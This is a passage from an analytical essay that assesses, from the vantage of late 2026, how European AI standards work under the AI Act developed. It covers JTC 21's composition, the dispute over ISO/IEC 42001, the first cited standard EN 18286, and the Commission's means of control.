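Baron and Kanevskaia support him on this point, despite their worries about governments. They call the idea of fair competition within a neutral institution "overly simplistic". Committee chairs can decide whether a group has reached consensus, and many work for companies with a stake in the result. Participants have repeatedly accused chairs of favouring their employers, and one such dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 1982. Bjørkholt (2025), in *The Politics of International Standardization*, goes further and argues that standard-setting is inherently political and that its reputation for expertise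 hides this.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2022) writes that states hardly competed over technical standards for decades, which suggests that politics entered standard-setting only recently. But the Dutch think tank Clingendael notes that Western powers largely dominated the international bodies from the start. States may have competed so little as much because the West had no strong challenger as because the procedures were neutral.

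People in German standards work were also more open about politics than Lorenz suggests. Gabler (2021) presented *Internationale Normung und Standardisierung im Bereich neuer Technologien* to the German parliament on behalf of DIN in June 2021, two months before Lorenz's brief came out. The slides discuss standards as part of geopolitical competition and also describe DIN as a neutral platform. *Normen und Standards*, by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, asks the federal government to use standards deliberately as an instrument of economic policy and regulation.

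Lorenz's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that the committees were free of politics, but it does not show that diplomats would improve them. The critics mainly worry about whether the procedure is fair, and a system that already struggles with partisan chairs could get worse if governments compete for those posts too. His advice to play by the existing rules would reduce this risk, but only if other governments did the same.

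Grants to civil society are less intrusive than sending diplomats, but they raise the same problem. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, lists subsidies among the ways China encourages its companies to take part in international standards work. A European ministry that pays for campaigners to attend would be using a similar method, though for a different purpose. It could make the difference clearer by publishing the grants and leaving recipients free to oppose its position.

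## How the argument fared from 2021 to 2026

In 2020 Lorenz could say only that standards would probably affect what governments did about AI. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which depended on standards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Legislators specified what providers of these systems must achieve and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

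### From legal requirement to presumption

Article 17 of the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The article lists the topics these procedures must cover, but the company could reasonably wonder how much detail would satisfy an inspector.

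To settle such questions, the Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request listing the legal requirements that standards should cover. Experts in JTC 21 write the drafts. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national committees vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and its request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In February 2026, the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited there.

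Under Article 40's presumption of conformity, authorities must presume that a system which meets a cited standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements. Authorities can still challenge a company, but they must then prove that its system breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

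The company does not have to use a harmonised standard. BSI, the British standards body, describes the JTC 21 standards in its guide to them as "one possible way to approach compliance". The company could instead follow an international standard or its own methods and document how these satisfy the Act, though it would run a greater legal risk. Either way, it may assess its hiring software itself. Providers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards in full. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which create the same presumption. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

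### Five years to the first standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | JTC 21 starts work |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas, to be ready in 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | The Commission replaces its request to match the final law; CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
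| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Three weeks before that date, CEN and CENELEC had finished one standard and the Commission had cited none. The amendment, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as the hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

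The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 largely because standards and other help for companies were not ready. This is the clearest evidence that standards work affected AI governance, although Lorenz had expected standards to influence governments through their content, not through their late arrival.

EN 18286 describes how providers of AI systems can set up the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard took legal effect when it was cited in October. In early December 2026 it appeared to be the only standard cited under the Act. The standards on logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, 2026) were drafts in mid-2026. The Commission had also asked for standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness,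 among other things.

EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show that they are well organised, but they still lack cited standards for most of the properties that the Act requires of the AI system itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

### The quarrel over SC 42's standard

One cause of the delay was a dispute about whether Europe could use an existing international standard. In December 2023 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. Unlike the ethics report that the committee was planning in 2020, it sets requirements that companies can be certified as meeting. In 2025 SC 42 published requirements for the auditors who issue those certificates and guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people.

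According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with organisations, while the AI Act deals with products. They eventually agreed to start a separate European project and go through the international text line by line. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year.

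The two sides also disagreed about the word "risk", which means risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 but risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the AI Act. A company using the ISO meaning could weigh harm to people against its own profit, which the Act was not meant to allow. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this meaning until JTC 21 looked at it in the context of a law. The Commission agreed that the difference made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

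This episode supports Lorenz's advice to watch definitions while they are still in draft, because a choice with large consequences for human rights had passed through an international committee as a technical matter. The episode also shows that international standards had less influence in Europe than his 2021 brief suggested, since the Commission could decline to rely on one. A diplomat who worked only in SC 42 during those years would have helped write a standard that the EU then judged inadequate. JTC 21, which developed the European version, did not exist when Lorenz mapped the standards bodies.

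### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were on the committee or whom others described as members.

It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. The remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

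These shares are rough. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the sample missed many of them. The consultants' share may also be inflated, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some members would be more likely than others to mention theirs.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The Commission acknowledged in its reply that industry still made up the majority, but considered this natural for technical work and said civil society was better represented than in standards for other safety laws. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire, run by a group within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up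 more than half of the experts. The questionnaire may differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's count partly because some independents are consultants, whom the Observatory counted alongside companies. Outsiders cannot check this because the questionnaire results are on a platform closed to the public.

Headcounts also don't show how influence works. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert described people from seven countries making the same point in a meeting, who all turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society. An officer of another national committee said that at most five people actually write the standards.

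Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission answered that applying its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. In an attached reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond their usual practice.

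On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure that the process became more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Lorenz had conceded in 2021 that standards bodies lacked political legitimacy, a concession that matters more now that one of their AI standards has legal force.

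### How the Commission keeps control

In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) examine the dilemma this creates for the EU, which needs private bodies to write detailed rules that are too political to leave to them. They distinguish delegation, where a public authority grants a body some of its own power, from orchestration, where it enlists a body that already has authority. The Commission's means of control depend on which arrangement applies and on its relationship with the standards body.

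The Commission has strong formal means of influencing JTC 21. It writes the standardisation request, can refuse to cite the resulting standard, and can replace a poor standard with its own specifications. It also chooses which bodies to ask, and it left ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, out of the AI work, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained too much influence there.

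The Commission also has informal means of influence. By February 2026, seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They could not vote and did not draft, but they attended meetings and explained what the law required. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Experts who want the Commission to cite their work have good reason to follow such comments.

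Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU's tactics are robust, but that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Efforts to make up for delays illustrate the danger. In October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that allow some late AI standards to skip the final vote if the vote at the public enquiry is positive. National committees still have a say, but they lose their last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry. Critics of government involvement had feared that officials would politicise technical debates, but in this case pressure to meet a legal deadline changed the procedure.

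### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

Until the AI Act, the EU had used harmonised standards mainly for health and safety. A laboratory can test whether a toy catches fire, but Gornet and Maxwell object that it cannot test whether an AI system respects fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could carry out every prescribed step for finding and reducing bias, comply with the law, and still sell a system that discriminates.

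The best reply is that the presumption covers only specific duties in the Act. It does not certify respect for rights, and a rejected job applicant can still sue under discrimination law. Standards could even help her, because a court would have little to examine without records of the apparent discrimination. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation in standards work, doubts that private organisations should decide questions of rights, but she also wants standards to specify what happens when a system appears to discriminate, including who gets the data and who reads the report.

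This reply works well for EN 18286 and for logging. It is less convincing for risk management, because the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and somebody has to decide what that means. If JTC 21 sets a threshold and the Commission cites it, regulators will have to prove that a company meeting the threshold does not comply with the Act, and many will lack the staff to try. Companies will still face the uncertainty the standard was supposed to remove if JTC 21 sets no threshold.

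### Can standards keep up?

Standards bodies may also be better at recording settled practice than at handling technical detail that changes quickly. The evidence from JTC 21 mostly supports this. Its first finished standard concerns quality management, which industry had practised for decades before anyone applied it to AI. EU legislators also chose a faster instrument, a voluntary code of practice, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year with input from companies and others, and the Commission has endorsed it. Unlike a harmonised standard, it carries no presumption of conformity.

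Standards that take years to write can still be useful, because much of what regulators need does not change with each new model. Providers have to keep logs, assign responsibility and investigate failures whatever the technology. A standard can set these duties and leave test methods to documents that are easier to revise. The delay also had causes unrelated to the speed of AI, such as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 and the need to work from a law that was still changing. Even so, a foreign ministry concerned about the most advanced models would have had more to influence in the code of practice than in JTC 21.

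### The political forums

Lorenz had described much of what states had agreed on about AI as non-binding. The main exception since then is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, and countries outside Europe can join. But it is written in general terms, so engineers would still need something more detailed. It also exempts national security and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies that are not acting for public authorities.

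The UN's new bodies fit Lorenz's description better. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments and others together, but neither can make binding rules. In November 2026, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

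The European Commission, Parliament and Council created the AI Act, which gave EN 18286 its force. Political institutions therefore produced more binding law than Lorenz's contrast between political fora and standards bodies suggested, though mostly within the EU, where they can legislate.

### What foreign ministries did

There is little public evidence that the German Foreign Office or its European counterparts took up work on AI standards. All seven Commission observers in JTC 21 came from its digital department. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it had repeatedly and strongly encouraged national authorities to take part, which suggests that too few were doing so. Diplomats could have worked through national committees without any public record of it, since even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

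Lorenz's proposal to pay for civil society to attend standards meetings has fared better, though the money has not come through foreign ministries. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, not much more than the $300,000 Lorenz cited as the annual cost of a single engineer. The consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million. This support began well before his 2021 brief, so it did not result from his proposal, but its results are relevant to his argument. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and a trade unionist leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms and also receives EU money, chairs the working group that produced EN 18286.
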